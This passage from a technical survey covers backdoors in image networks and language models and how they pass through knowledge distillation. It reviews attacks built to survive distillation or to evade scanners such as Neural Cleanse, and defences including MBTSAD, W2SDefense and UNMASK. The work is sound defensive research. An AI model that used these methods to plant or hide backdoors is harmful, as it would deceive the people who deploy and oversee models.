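| Neural attention distillation | 3.57% | 40.11% | 62.24% |
| DHBE | 0.05% | 0.28% | 1.20% |

Fine-tuning and attention distillation evidently weakened the response to the trigger without eliminating it. Covering parts of the image cannot explain the high ASRs after these two methods, because the DHBE networks were tested with the same nine patches and rarely predicted the target class. This supports the suspicion that part of the backdoor can remain after attention distillation even when the ASR is low.

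Part of DHBE's effect comes from changes in the student's batch normalisation statistics. When Yan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero, which removed the patches from the loss, the ASR still fell from 100% to 8.9%. The images with patches still passed through the student during training and changed these statistics, which weakened its response to the trigger.

The method's main restriction is the shape of the triggers. Its generator made 5 × 5 patches, and all nine backdoors used square patches of that size or smaller. A 7 × 7 generator also removed patches of other sizes but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The experiments did not include a trigger that covers the whole image.

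DHBE also assumes that a trigger changes an image much less than changing its class would. Yan and colleagues measure this by adding up the changes to all pixel values. A 5 × 5 trigger on CIFAR-10 changes an image by at most 75, while cats and dogs, the closest pair of classes, are 283 apart. By the same formula, a pattern blended in at 20%, as in the Blend attack, could change an image by up to 614. A student insensitive to all changes of that size might no longer tell cats from dogs.

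*Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) treats high activation variance as a sign of disorder and adds a loss to reduce it, without searching for triggers. This made students more resistant to backdoors while preserving their accuracy.

### Generated images with independent labels

Synthetic images are less risky when the backdoored network doesn't label them. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven repair methods, including neural attention distillation, with different substitutes for the usual clean set. Some images came from generative models and others from outside collections. All had class labels, so the repair did not depend on the suspect network's predictions. The next table gives results for plain fine-tuning of a PreAct-ResNet18 with a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10.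 Each cell lists clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| Images for the repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out CIFAR-10 images | 88.72 / 1.90 | 89.05 / 1.50 |
| Generated images | 86.19 / 3.23 | 87.60 / 1.72 |
| Photographs from ImageNet | 76.42 / 1.67 | 85.06 / 1.14 |

The backdoor was nearly gone in every case, but unfamiliar images lowered clean accuracy. Wei and colleagues suggest that such images push the network further from its backdoored starting point, which helps remove the backdoor but also hurts performance on the ordinary task. Methods that retrain the weights were more sensitive to this than methods that change only a few neurons.

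On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, sharpness-aware fine-tuning with generated images lowered the ASR of BadNets to 0.04% but also reduced clean accuracy to only 15.39%.

Calibration, Wei and colleagues' remedy, slightly alters each image before the repair so that the backdoored network $f$ classifies it correctly:

$$\min_{g}\; \sum_i L\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \|g(x_i) - x_i\|_\infty \le 0.1$$

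The function $g$ adds a separate perturbation to each image, changing each pixel value by at most 0.1. This brings the images closer to what the network learned in training. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy to 39.62%, which is still poor, with an ASR of 0.09%.

Calibration also gives the backdoored network some influence over the images again. Adding the trigger to an image of the target class would lower the loss, and training on that image with its correct label would reinforce the backdoor. Wei and colleagues saw no sign of triggers in the altered images, and the ASR changed little in most tests.

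Generated data have also worked for other kinds of network. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) repairs CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, by fine-tuning it on synthetic pairs of images and captions. With 250,000 or 500,000 pairs, it removed a backdoor with a striped trigger and slightly lowered ordinary performance. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) repairs backdoored image generators. It found no significant difference between synthetic and real images for the final fine-tuning. Neither result applies directly to a fresh student that learns from a backdoored teacher's outputs. For such a student, a trusted generator would prevent the teacher from biasing the images towards the trigger, but the teacher would still supply the labels.

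The generator also has to be trustworthy. In *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), the attacker fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, on poisoned pictures of the target class. The model then reproduces the trigger in the images it generates, and a classifier trained on those images learns the backdoor. The generated images were close in quality to those from a model fine-tuned the same way on clean pictures, so a user who judges a transfer set by its realism would have little warning.

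## What carries a backdoor from teacher to student in image models

A student that starts from new weights and sees only clean images usually doesn't learn its teacher's backdoor, as Hong and colleagues found for most of the ten attacks they tested. But an attacker who expects users to distil the teacher can prepare it so that the backdoor transfers. Experiments with such teachers help show what carries a backdoor when nobody has added triggers to the transfer set. The carrier could be input features that also occur in clean images, the teacher's output probabilities, or its internal activations.

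### Triggers that clean images already contain

*INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) uses high contrast as the trigger, measured by the variance of an image's grey values. Some ordinary photographs have high contrast, so a transfer set contains the trigger even if the attacker never had access to the set. The attacker poisons only the teacher's training data, either changing the labels or leaving them correct.

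Liu and colleagues compared this trigger with WaNet and three other standard attacks. LIRA adds faint noise computed for each image, while Sleeper Agent and Narcissus leave the labels of the poisoned images correct. The teacher was a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. CINIC-10, used in the last column, has the same ten classes and mixes CIFAR-10 images with photographs from ImageNet. All figures are attack success rates (ASR) in percent.

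| Attack | Teacher | Student with the same architecture | GoogLeNet student | Same architecture, distilled on CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 98.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| LIRA | 95.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Sleeper Agent | 78.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Narcissus | 99.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Contrast, changed labels | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.1 |
| Contrast, correct labels | 98.9 | 94.3 | 95.1 | 98.8 |

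The attack success rate (ASR) of the four standard backdoors in the students was about what ordinary mistakes would produce, while the contrast backdoor transferred almost completely. Results on traffic signs were similar, with an ASR of at most 2.6% for the standard attacks and at least 85.3% for contrast.

The teacher assigns high-contrast images to the target class, including clean ones in the transfer set, and the student learns this from the teacher's outputs. In the version with changed labels, about 1% of the training images had enough contrast to count as triggers. In the linear model described earlier, that share was enough to pass on most of the trigger weight within 1,000 updates. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) explains transfer in language models in a similar way, since triggers that are rare in the distillation data mostly fail to transfer.

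Liu and colleagues also prove that contrast is distributed similarly in different datasets, but they assume that the pixels of an image are independent. If they were, the variance of a 32 × 32 image would differ by only about 4% from one image to the next, and hardly any image would have unusually high or low contrast. The CINIC-10 result is better evidence, although that dataset partly overlaps with CIFAR-10.

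The paper doesn't name the distillation loss, so it is unclear whether correct labels could have counteracted the teacher's outputs on high-contrast images. It also doesn't report how a clean network classifies images with the trigger. A clean network's ordinary mistakes are unlikely to put nearly all of these images in the one class the attacker chose, but for other triggers this comparison matters a great deal.

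### Teachers prepared for distillation

In *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe what they present as the first backdoor designed to survive distillation. While training the teacher, the attacker simulates distillation with a stand-in student and adjusts the trigger. The attack success rate, averaged over students with several different architectures, was 95.92% on MNIST, 94.79% on CIFAR-10 and 90.19% on traffic signs. It stayed above 91% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they varied the conditions of distillation.

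In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) prepare a teacher that hardly responds to the trigger. They call this a distillation-conditional backdoor because the attack works only in the student. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-50 teacher had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.50%. They distilled it into three small networks, MobileNet-V2, ShuffleNet-V2 and EfficientViT, using three kinds of distillation, and the students' ASR ranged from 77.28% to 99.94%. On 50 classes of ImageNet, the teacher's ASR was 2.12% and the students' ranged from 52.98% to 91.96%.

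This attack also uses a simulated student. Removing it lowered the ASR after output matching from 99.94% to 82.92% for MobileNet-V2 and from 86.31% to 31.42% for EfficientViT, a transformer whose architecture differs more from the teacher's. Replacing the optimised trigger with a plain white patch had an even larger effect, leaving the students' ASR at only 1% to 2%.

### Triggers that fool clean networks

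An image pattern can push a network towards a chosen class even if nobody has tampered with the network. Researchers call a pattern that works on most images a universal adversarial perturbation, and such patterns often work on several architectures. A student may therefore respond to one without having learned that response from a backdoored teacher.

Wang and Zhao (2025) argue in *BackWeak* that this accounts for much of the apparent transfer in the two attacks that simulate distillation. To check, they ran Ma and colleagues' clean-teacher control with optimised triggers instead of a white patch, keeping the data, distillation method and student architecture the same. Only an ASR above the control's is evidence that the backdoor transferred.

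The next table gives their results, as ASRs in percent, for MobileNet-V2 students trained by output matching with ResNet-34 teachers. Wang and Zhao wrote their own version of the attack by Ge and colleagues because no public code was available.

| Trigger and data | Clean teacher | Its student | Backdoored teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 94.41 | 95.64 | 97.64 | 91.62 |
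| Ge and colleagues, 50 ImageNet classes | 1.18 | 0.77 | 90.09 | 62.02 |
| Wang and Zhao, CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 3.73 | 99.97 | 97.50 |
| Wang and Zhao, 50 ImageNet classes | 5.76 | 2.49 | 99.92 | 81.43 |

On CIFAR-10, the trigger in the first row worked slightly better on the clean teacher's student than on the backdoored teacher's student, so its ASR of 91.62% is not evidence of transfer.

The ImageNet result passes the control, but the backdoored teacher classified only 27.34% of clean images correctly. Wang and Zhao also report that the trigger increased the share of images this teacher assigned to the target class by only 17.63 percentage points. The teacher must therefore have assigned about 73% of ordinary images to that class without any trigger, and its student about 45%. A user would notice such a teacher immediately. The cause could be the re-implementation or the unusually faint trigger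 it had to use, so this result is weak evidence about the original attack.

Wang and Zhao also weakened the trigger until it had no effect on a clean teacher. The students' ASR then fell to between 6.71% and 19.00%. But the backdoored teacher's ASR was only 8.09%, so there was hardly any backdoor to transfer.

### Why a dormant backdoor may not be one

The criticism applies even more directly to the distillation-conditional attack. Chen and colleagues optimise a trigger to mislead both a clean teacher and a clean student, then train the teacher not to respond to it. They report an ASR of exactly 0 for all clean networks but don't state which trigger they tested. With the optimised trigger, the ASR should have been high.

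On this account, the student is vulnerable because it doesn't learn the teacher's resistance to the trigger. Suppose the trigger raises the target score by 8 in any accurate network, and the teacher has learned a correction of −8 that applies only when the trigger is present. Clean images never activate the correction, so the student doesn't learn it, just as a student normally doesn't learn a backdoor that clean images never activate. The trigger therefore raises the student's target score by the full 8.

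To test this, Wang and Zhao built a simplified version of the attack without the simulated student and varied the strength of the trigger. With the strongest trigger, MobileNet-V2 students reached an ASR of 84% to 88%, but the trigger also increased a clean teacher's target-class predictions by 89.80 percentage points. With the weakest trigger, the students' ASR was below 5%. When Wang and Zhao substituted their own trigger, which hardly affects clean networks, the ASR was about 2%.

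They conclude that the attack hides an adversarial pattern in the teacher rather than implanting a transferable backdoor. The results support this for the simplified version. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, the simulated student raised the ASR considerably, especially for EfficientViT, so the full attack may also make the student more vulnerable than a clean one. Testing the original trigger on students of a clean teacher would show by how much. The user is at risk either way, but repairing the teacher may not remove the risk if clean networks are vulnerable too.

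### A bias in the teacher's smaller probabilities

Wang and Zhao's own attack provides better evidence of transfer through clean images, because its trigger rarely worked on models without the backdoor. Its ASR was at most 5.76% on clean ResNet-34 teachers and 4.54% on their students. The victim distilled the student on the half of the training data that the attacker had not used. The attack didn't require a simulated student.

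Whether the backdoor passed to the student depended on how the teacher had learned it. Two teachers with the same trigger both had an ASR of about 100%, but the students of one had an ASR of about 4% and the students of the other 97% to 99%, so a teacher's ASR does not predict its student's. Wang and Zhao explain that the first teacher had learned the backdoor separately from its ordinary task, while in the second the two were entangled, so the backdoor slightly changed the outputs for clean images. The second teacher was also less accurate, at 87.17% compared with 91.17%.

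Even a plain white patch transferred from a teacher of the second kind, with an ASR of 75.26% in the student after output matching. In Hong and colleagues' tests with ordinary backdoored teachers, BadNets-style patches had an ASR of only 4% to 9% in the student. So a student can inherit a backdoor even when the trigger looks nothing like the clean images.

Two settings of output matching, the teacher's weight in the loss and the temperature, show that the teacher's probabilities carry the backdoor. These are the results for MobileNet-V2 students on CIFAR-10:

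| Teacher's weight | Temperature | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 18.51% | 90.11% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 86.14% | 90.21% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 97.43% | 89.75% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 99.49% | 88.07% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 21.09% | 89.04% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 96.00% | 89.91% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 97.12% | 89.66% |

At a temperature of 1, the student learns mainly from the teacher's top class, and most of the backdoor fails to transfer. The smaller probabilities the teacher gives the other classes must therefore carry most of the signal. Pang and colleagues' WaNet results also suggest this, since the attack success rate fell when their students learned only the teacher's top class.

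Wang and Zhao's figures allow a rough estimate of how often the teacher ranks the target class first on clean images, although the paper doesn't measure the teacher's probabilities on those images directly. The rate is about 11% on CIFAR-10, where the true share is 10%, and about 5% on the ImageNet classes, where the true share is 2%. The bias barely shows in the teacher's top answers on CIFAR-10 but is noticeable on ImageNet.

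### Outputs, features and relations

Both recent studies kept the backdoored teacher fixed and varied the distillation method. Besides matching outputs or internal activations (features), they tested relation matching, which compares patterns across classes and images, such as which images get the highest probability for a given class.

Each cell below gives the ASR in percent for three students. The first is MobileNet-V2, the second is ShuffleNet-V2, and the third is EfficientViT for Chen and colleagues or DenseNet-BC-121 for Wang and Zhao.

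| Study and data | Teacher and its ASR | Outputs | Features | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, 1.5 | 99.9 / 99.0 / 86.3 | 99.9 / 98.2 / 77.3 | 99.9 / 98.4 / 90.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, ImageNet classes | ResNet-50, 2.1 | 81.7 / 72.9 / 53.6 | 74.3 / 57.6 / 53.0 | 92.0 / 62.6 / 61.2 |
| Wang and Zhao, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34, 99.97 | 97.5 / 93.1 / 99.2 | 99.0 / 89.1 / 99.9 | 97.9 / 60.8 / 97.8 |
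| Wang and Zhao, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, 99.9 | 99.3 / 98.9 / 99.4 | 90.2 / 53.5 / 99.3 | 99.9 / 99.6 / 99.8 |
| Wang and Zhao, CIFAR-10 | RegNetY, 99.9 | 96.6 / 94.4 / 98.1 | 96.8 / 65.4 / 99.9 | 97.4 / 57.2 / 96.0 |
| Wang and Zhao, ImageNet classes | ResNet-34, 99.9 | 81.4 / 69.7 / 75.9 | 97.1 / 98.5 / 91.9 | 95.8 / 78.9 / 94.6 |

Every method gave every student an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 50%. The ranking of the methods differed between studies. On the ImageNet classes, feature matching gave the highest average ASR in Wang and Zhao's study and the lowest in Chen and colleagues'. The student's architecture can matter as much as the method. With the VGG-16 teacher, feature matching gave an ASR of 53.5% for ShuffleNet-V2 and 99.3% for DenseNet-BC-121.

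Correct labels could explain some of the differences. In Wang and Zhao's output matching, half of the loss was based on correct labels, which may have counteracted the teacher's bias, whereas matching features directly requires no labels.

The comparison shows that a teacher's outputs alone can carry a backdoor, but it is weaker evidence about internal activations. Both studies took their feature matching from a method in which the student reuses the teacher's final classifier. A student that matches the features entering that classifier will also closely match the teacher's outputs. Relation matching, as used here, also uses the networks' predictions. Neither study tests whether activations in earlier layers can pass on a backdoor that doesn't show in the outputs on clean images.

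### What a defender can check

Before distillation, the defender should find out where the transfer set came from, because the attack by Ma and colleagues works even with a clean teacher. If the images have labels, the defender can also check the teacher's mistakes. A teacher with the contrast backdoor should assign many high-contrast images to one wrong class. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering images by common statistics could counter their attack, but a defender may not know which statistic to check.

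Counting how often the teacher predicts each class would probably reveal the bias in Wang and Zhao's ImageNet teacher but not in their CIFAR-10 teacher. To find the bias in the CIFAR-10 teacher, the defender would have to look for a class that gets unusually high probability even when it isn't the top prediction. Nobody has tested either check on these teachers, and networks without a backdoor may also favour some classes.

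Passing a backdoor scan is weak evidence that a teacher is safe to distil. Neural Cleanse, a common detector, searches for an unusually small pattern that makes a model classify images as a single class. It missed the target class in all three teachers that Chen and colleagues tested, and wrongly flagged two other classes in one of them. The misses are unsurprising, since the trigger doesn't work in those teachers. SCALE-UP, which looks for predictions that stay stable as an image gets brighter, also missed Wang and Zhao's trigger, even though that trigger worked almost every time in the teacher.

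Repairing the teacher first was more effective. Wang and Zhao applied neural attention distillation to three backdoored teachers before distilling them into MobileNet-V2. The students' ASR fell from 97–99% to 3–10%, no higher than in students of clean teachers. The students lost 2.6 to 5.4 percentage points of clean accuracy, while the teachers lost 9 to 24. A user can repair the teacher and then compress it, which addresses the criticism in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* that attention distillation does not produce a smaller network.

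Users with labelled data can also give the teacher less weight or lower the temperature. In Wang and Zhao's tests, reducing the teacher's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 cut the attack success rate from 97.43% to 18.51% without lowering accuracy. But the user in these tests had 25,000 labelled images, and a student trained on the labels alone might have been just as accurate.

Chen and colleagues recommend scanning the student after distillation, even if its teacher passed. A pattern that changes the student's predictions could still be an ordinary adversarial perturbation, so the defender needs a comparison. If a trusted teacher is available, the defender can distil it in the same way and search both students for such patterns. Otherwise, the defender can use a student trained only on trusted labels as the comparison. If the suspect student is vulnerable to a much smaller or fainter pattern than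 the comparison student, a transferred backdoor is a likely explanation.

This search would probably miss a contrast trigger, which has no fixed pattern. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse gave networks with that backdoor about the same score as clean ones. The defender can instead vary contrast, brightness and similar properties of the test images and check whether the student's mistakes begin to concentrate in one class.

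## Repairing a backdoored language model with a teacher

An attention map for an image network records where in the image a layer is active, but text has no spatial grid. A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a vector for every token, called its hidden state. A student can match the teacher's hidden states directly. It can also match the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other token, or the output probabilities, which cover the classes in a classifier and the next token in most models that write text.

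Comparing hidden states or attention weights token by token only works if the teacher and the backdoored model split text into the same tokens. A retrained copy of the backdoored model always splits text the same way as the original, but a smaller model from another family usually doesn't, which limits the training signals it can provide as a teacher.

### Attention distillation for BERT

*MBTSAD* (Ding, Niu and Yi, 2025) adapts neural attention distillation to BERT. It combines an attention loss of the same form as Li and colleagues' with a hidden-state loss from TinyBERT, a method for compressing BERT.

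The teacher is again a retrained copy of the backdoored network. Before retraining, the defender splits some words in each clean text in two at random places, so "beauty" may become "be auty". Each text yields three altered versions, all with the original label. The backdoored network is the student, and both networks process the altered texts during distillation.

Each layer of BERT has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights. The weights of head $j$ in layer $n$ form a matrix $A^{n,j}$ with one row and one column per token. The attention loss squares every entry, adds up the $H$ heads and compares the teacher $T$ with the student $S$:

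$$M^n = \sum_{j=1}^{H} \big(A^{n,j}\big)^2, \qquad L_a = \sum_n \left\| \frac{M^n_T}{\|M^n_T\|_2} - \frac{M^n_S}{\|M^n_S\|_2} \right\|_2$$

This is the squared-sum loss from image networks, with heads in place of channels and pairs of tokens in place of positions. The total loss is

$$L = L_a + \alpha\, L_{CE} + \beta\, L_h$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy on the correct labels. The hidden-state loss $L_h$ adds up the mean squared differences between the two networks' hidden states over all layers, including the word embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer.

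The clean texts don't contain the trigger, so these matrices have no row or column for it. As in image networks, the repair can affect the backdoor only through weights that also process clean inputs.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 (single sentences) and IMDb (whole reviews), which the network classifies as positive or negative. They used a BadNets-style attack with inserted words and two attacks on the early parts of the network: layer weight poisoning (LWP), which places the backdoor in the lower layers, and embedding poisoning (EP), which changes only the embedding of a single word. The defender had 20% of the clean training data. The first four columns of numbers give the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

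| Attack and data | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Teacher | Student | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, SST-2 | 89.88 | 65.02 | 33.38 | 9.65 | 91.32 → 90.17 |
| BadNets, IMDb | 89.94 | 85.77 | 38.46 | 17.24 | 93.48 → 92.92 |
| LWP, SST-2 | 94.41 | 93.43 | 25.98 | 15.90 | 90.66 → 90.72 |
| LWP, IMDb | 95.50 | 95.47 | 30.80 | 16.26 | 92.87 → 93.01 |
| EP, SST-2 | 95.17 | 93.78 | 38.38 | 12.83 | 91.21 → 89.07 |
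| EP, IMDb | 98.66 | 84.03 | 40.15 | 9.64 | 94.03 → 93.65 |
| Average | 93.93 | 86.25 | 34.53 | 13.59 | 92.26 → 91.59 |

The student had a lower ASR than its teacher in all six cases. This is more direct evidence than the original image experiments provide, because Li and colleagues did not report their teachers' ASR.

If a two-class network is 90% accurate and errs equally often in both directions, ordinary mistakes alone would give an ASR of about 10%. The BadNets backdoor on SST-2 therefore has no measurable effect left. The other five results are about two to ten percentage points higher than ordinary mistakes would explain.

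Fine-mixing, an older repair, mixes the backdoored weights with those of the original pre-trained BERT and then fine-tunes the result. In the same tests, it left a slightly lower average ASR of 10.89%, with a clean accuracy of 90.45%. Unlike Fine-mixing, distillation works even when no original weights exist, for example because somebody has changed the model's architecture.

An ablation trained the student with different combinations of losses. Averaged over the same six cases, the results are:

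| Losses | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 45.05% | 91.47% |
| Labels and attention weights | 30.10% | 89.78% |
| Labels and hidden states | 24.10% | 91.33% |
| All three | 13.59% | 91.59% |

The hidden-state loss evidently helps remove the backdoor as well as preserve accuracy, since it left a lower attack success rate than the attention loss in five of the six cases. Ding and colleagues credit the attention loss with removing the backdoor and present the hidden-state loss as a way to preserve accuracy.

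The labels-only student trained on the same altered texts as the teacher at 25 times the learning rate, but its average ASR was still higher than the teacher's. Large updates alone therefore don't explain the benefit of distillation here, although they may explain part of it in image networks.

Cutting words in two was important against the attacks on early layers. For LWP on SST-2, retraining on text with cut words left an ASR of 25.98%, while four other ways of altering the text left 81% to 94%. Cutting may help because it creates many rare fragments, some similar to the triggers, in texts with correct labels. But against BadNets, a mixture of common word-level edits did better than cutting, leaving an ASR of 27.19% compared with 33.38%.

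These results cover only triggers made of inserted words. Ding and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do.

### A small clean teacher for a large model

Large language models have billions of weights, so many users adapt them with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. This saves computation, but the backdoor remains in the original weights, so the added matrices have to counteract it. Ordinary training on clean text provides little signal for doing so.

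Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, propose a much smaller teacher with no backdoor. Their method, W2SDefense, has two stages:

1. Take a clean copy of BERT, which has 110 million weights, and train all of them on clean labelled data for the task. An extra linear layer, $h_T = Wh + b$, turns BERT's final hidden state $h$ into a vector of the same length as the student's.
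2. Train LoRA matrices in the backdoored model on the same data, with BERT as the teacher.

The student's loss has three parts:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{CE} + \beta\, \tau^2 D_{KL}(q^T\|q^S) + \gamma\, \operatorname{mean}\big[(h_S - h_T)^2\big]$$

The first part of the loss is the cross-entropy on the correct labels. The second matches the class probabilities at a temperature of 2, and the third matches the final hidden states. Comparing every token, as Ding and colleagues do, would be difficult because BERT and the student split text differently.

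Zhao and colleagues tested LLaMA3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three classification tasks: SST-2, CR (customer reviews) and AG's News (news articles in four classes). Their BadNet attack uses a rare letter string as its trigger, InSent uses a fixed phrase, and SynAttack uses a particular sentence structure. Each cell in the table gives two ASRs in percent, the first after ordinary LoRA training on clean data and the second after W2SDefense.

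| Data and attack | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BadNet | 99.78 → 2.20 | 99.78 → 6.27 | 92.85 → 7.04 |
| SST-2, InSent | 99.89 → 9.79 | 90.21 → 10.01 | 83.06 → 10.89 |
| SST-2, SynAttack | 17.27 → 15.62 | 17.38 → 14.41 | 24.64 → 17.05 |
| CR, BadNet | 100 → 6.24 | 100 → 8.32 | 86.07 → 2.91 |
| CR, InSent | 99.79 → 17.88 | 82.33 → 10.60 | 100 → 4.99 |
| CR, SynAttack | 21.25 → 15.83 | 17.29 → 8.96 | 22.29 → 15.83 |
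| AG's News, BadNet | 83.60 → 7.07 | 98.00 → 9.33 | 98.53 → 6.80 |
| AG's News, InSent | 90.67 → 8.67 | 91.60 → 32.80 | 99.47 → 8.40 |
| AG's News, SynAttack | 94.80 → 37.60 | 95.20 → 46.80 | 77.60 → 16.40 |

W2SDefense works well against the inserted letters and, with one clear exception, against the inserted phrase. Clean accuracy was at most 2.84 points lower than with LoRA training, and sometimes higher. On SST-2, LLaMA3 still had an accuracy of 95.83%. Ordinary mistakes at that accuracy would produce an ASR of about 4%, so its ASR of 2.20% shows no sign of the backdoor.

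The SynAttack results are harder to interpret. On SST-2 and CR, clean LoRA training had already reduced the ASR to between 17% and 25%, which left little to remove. On AG's News, the backdoor survived LoRA training, and W2SDefense left an ASR of 46.80% in Vicuna, where ordinary mistakes would produce only 2% to 3%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that backdoors are harder to remove when a task has several classes. But BadNet fell below 10% on the same task, so the kind of trigger must matter too. SynAttack's trigger is a sentence structure that also occurs in ordinary text, and rewriting a text to fit it may cause mistakes even in a model without a backdoor. Testing the rewritten texts on such a model would show how many.

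Another weak result comes from ProAttack, which uses the wording of the prompt as the trigger. Qwen2.5's ASR was still 33.66%, although Vicuna's fell to 4.95%.

The method also seems harmless to models that have no backdoor. On SST-2, it changed the accuracy of clean versions of the three models by between −0.28 and +0.60 points. Abad and colleagues found that most papers on repair omit this test.

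### Hidden states and outputs

Zhao and colleagues left out one or both of the teacher's losses to find out which loss removes the backdoor. They used the InSent attack on SST-2. Each cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy, in percent.

| Losses | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.89 / 95.72 | 90.21 / 96.21 | 83.06 / 96.38 |
| Labels and outputs | 84.27 / 96.32 | 91.20 / 96.16 | 68.54 / 95.94 |
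| Labels and hidden states | 5.39 / 94.40 | 5.83 / 95.55 | 32.56 / 94.12 |
| All three | 9.13 / 95.17 | 10.89 / 96.27 | 10.89 / 94.07 |

On LLaMA3 and Vicuna, matching hidden states accounts for nearly all of the reduction in ASR, and also matching the outputs raises the ASR slightly. On Qwen2.5, neither loss is enough alone, but together they reduce the ASR to 10.89%.

Output matching probably fails on its own because the backdoored student already classifies clean text correctly. Its outputs agree with BERT's, so the loss is small and changes the student little. There is no reason to expect BERT's final hidden state to resemble LLaMA3's, even when the two vectors have the same length. Matching it therefore requires a large change to the student, which may disrupt the association between the trigger and the target class.

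This would also fit the failure of raw activation matching in image networks, where the student already resembled its teacher.

If so, the size of the change may matter more than BERT's knowledge of the task. Results from full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights without a teacher, provide some support. Against BadNet on SST-2, full fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 7.37% on LLaMA3 and 17.38% on Vicuna, while LoRA training left it at 99.78% on both. But on Qwen2.5, the ASR was 80.74% after full fine-tuning and 7.04% after W2SDefense, so a teacher can add a great deal. A useful control would replace BERT's hidden states with an arbitrary vector for each class. If the ASR fell just as far, the student would not need a teacher's features.

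The loss weights also limit what the ablation can show. Zhao and colleagues set $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.001 or 0.2, depending on the dataset and the model. A loss may look ineffective only because its weight is small. When they varied the weights on LLaMA3, output matching gave the steadier protection, which seems to conflict with the ablation.

The W2SDefense paper also offers a theoretical explanation, which is that the method increases the information the student's internal features contain about the correct answer and thereby helps the student forget the backdoor. However, the paper states this increase as an inequality without deriving it, and more information about the correct answer on clean text would not determine how the student responds to the trigger.

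### Labels, a trusted teacher and longer answers

W2SDefense assumes a clean labelled training set large enough to train BERT for the task. For AG's News, Zhao and colleagues used 8,000 articles. The trained BERT is already a trustworthy classifier, so repairing the large model is worthwhile only if the repaired model performs better than BERT. The published comparisons don't include BERT's accuracy.

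The user also has to trust the teacher. GPT-2 worked as well as BERT in this role, leaving an ASR of 0% to 4.62% against BadNet on SST-2, and Zhao and colleagues assume that the user can download a clean copy of either from an official source. But if official sources are trustworthy, the user could often download a clean copy of the large model too and adapt it with LoRA. The method makes most sense for users who paid somebody else to train the large model and cannot repeat the training.

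Two tests of W2SDefense go beyond classification. The teacher was a smaller model with the same architecture as the backdoored Qwen2.5. The method lowered Qwen2.5's ASR from 95.62% to 0.19% when it summarised radiology reports, and to about 3% when it solved mathematical problems. The attacker wanted a fixed answer in each test, which was a sentence saying that there was no cause for concern in the radiology summaries and the number 0 in the mathematical problems, so the results don't show how the method would handle a backdoor that changes longer answers in more varied ways.

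### Using the model's own clean answers

A backdoored model normally answers correctly when the trigger is absent, so it can serve as its own teacher once the defender knows the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a defence called UNMASK. A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of masks, or blanks. It predicts all the masked positions in parallel and fills them in over several steps. It can also predict a masked word in the prompt, which helps the defender find the trigger.

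UNMASK gives each token in a prompt a suspicion score, the product of two measures. The first is influence. The defender masks the token and measures how much the model's first predictions for the answer change. The second is independence, which compares the probability $c$ that the model gives the token when it sees the rest of the prompt with the probability $m$ when the whole prompt is masked:

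$$\text{independence} = \frac{m}{m+c}$$

An ordinary word is easier to predict from its context than a trigger that has nothing to do with the prompt. With $m=0.001$ and $c=0.2$, the word's independence is about 0.005. The trigger might have $m=0.0001$ and $c=0.00001$, which gives about 0.91. If masking either token changes the answer by the same amount, the trigger's suspicion score is about 180 times the word's. The token with the highest score is the suspected trigger.

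For the repair, the defender freezes a copy of the backdoored model as the teacher and trains LoRA matrices in another copy, the student. The teacher receives a clean prompt $x$, and the student receives both $x$ and $x^{+}$, the same prompt with the suspected trigger inserted. The loss is

$$\sum_j D_{KL}\big(p^T_j(x)\,\|\,p^S_j(x^{+})\big) + \beta \sum_j D_{KL}\big(p^T_j(x)\,\|\,p^S_j(x)\big)$$

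where $p_j$ is the predicted distribution over tokens at position $j$ of a fully masked answer, and $\beta = 1$. The first sum trains the student to answer prompts with the trigger as the teacher answers them without it. The second preserves its answers to clean prompts.

This loss acts on the trigger directly, unlike repairs that use only clean inputs. In the linear model of distillation, the trigger feature $b$ is now 1 in half of the student's inputs, so its weight receives a large gradient. Retraining on images with the trigger and their correct labels has a similar effect, but UNMASK needs no labels because the teacher supplies the targets.

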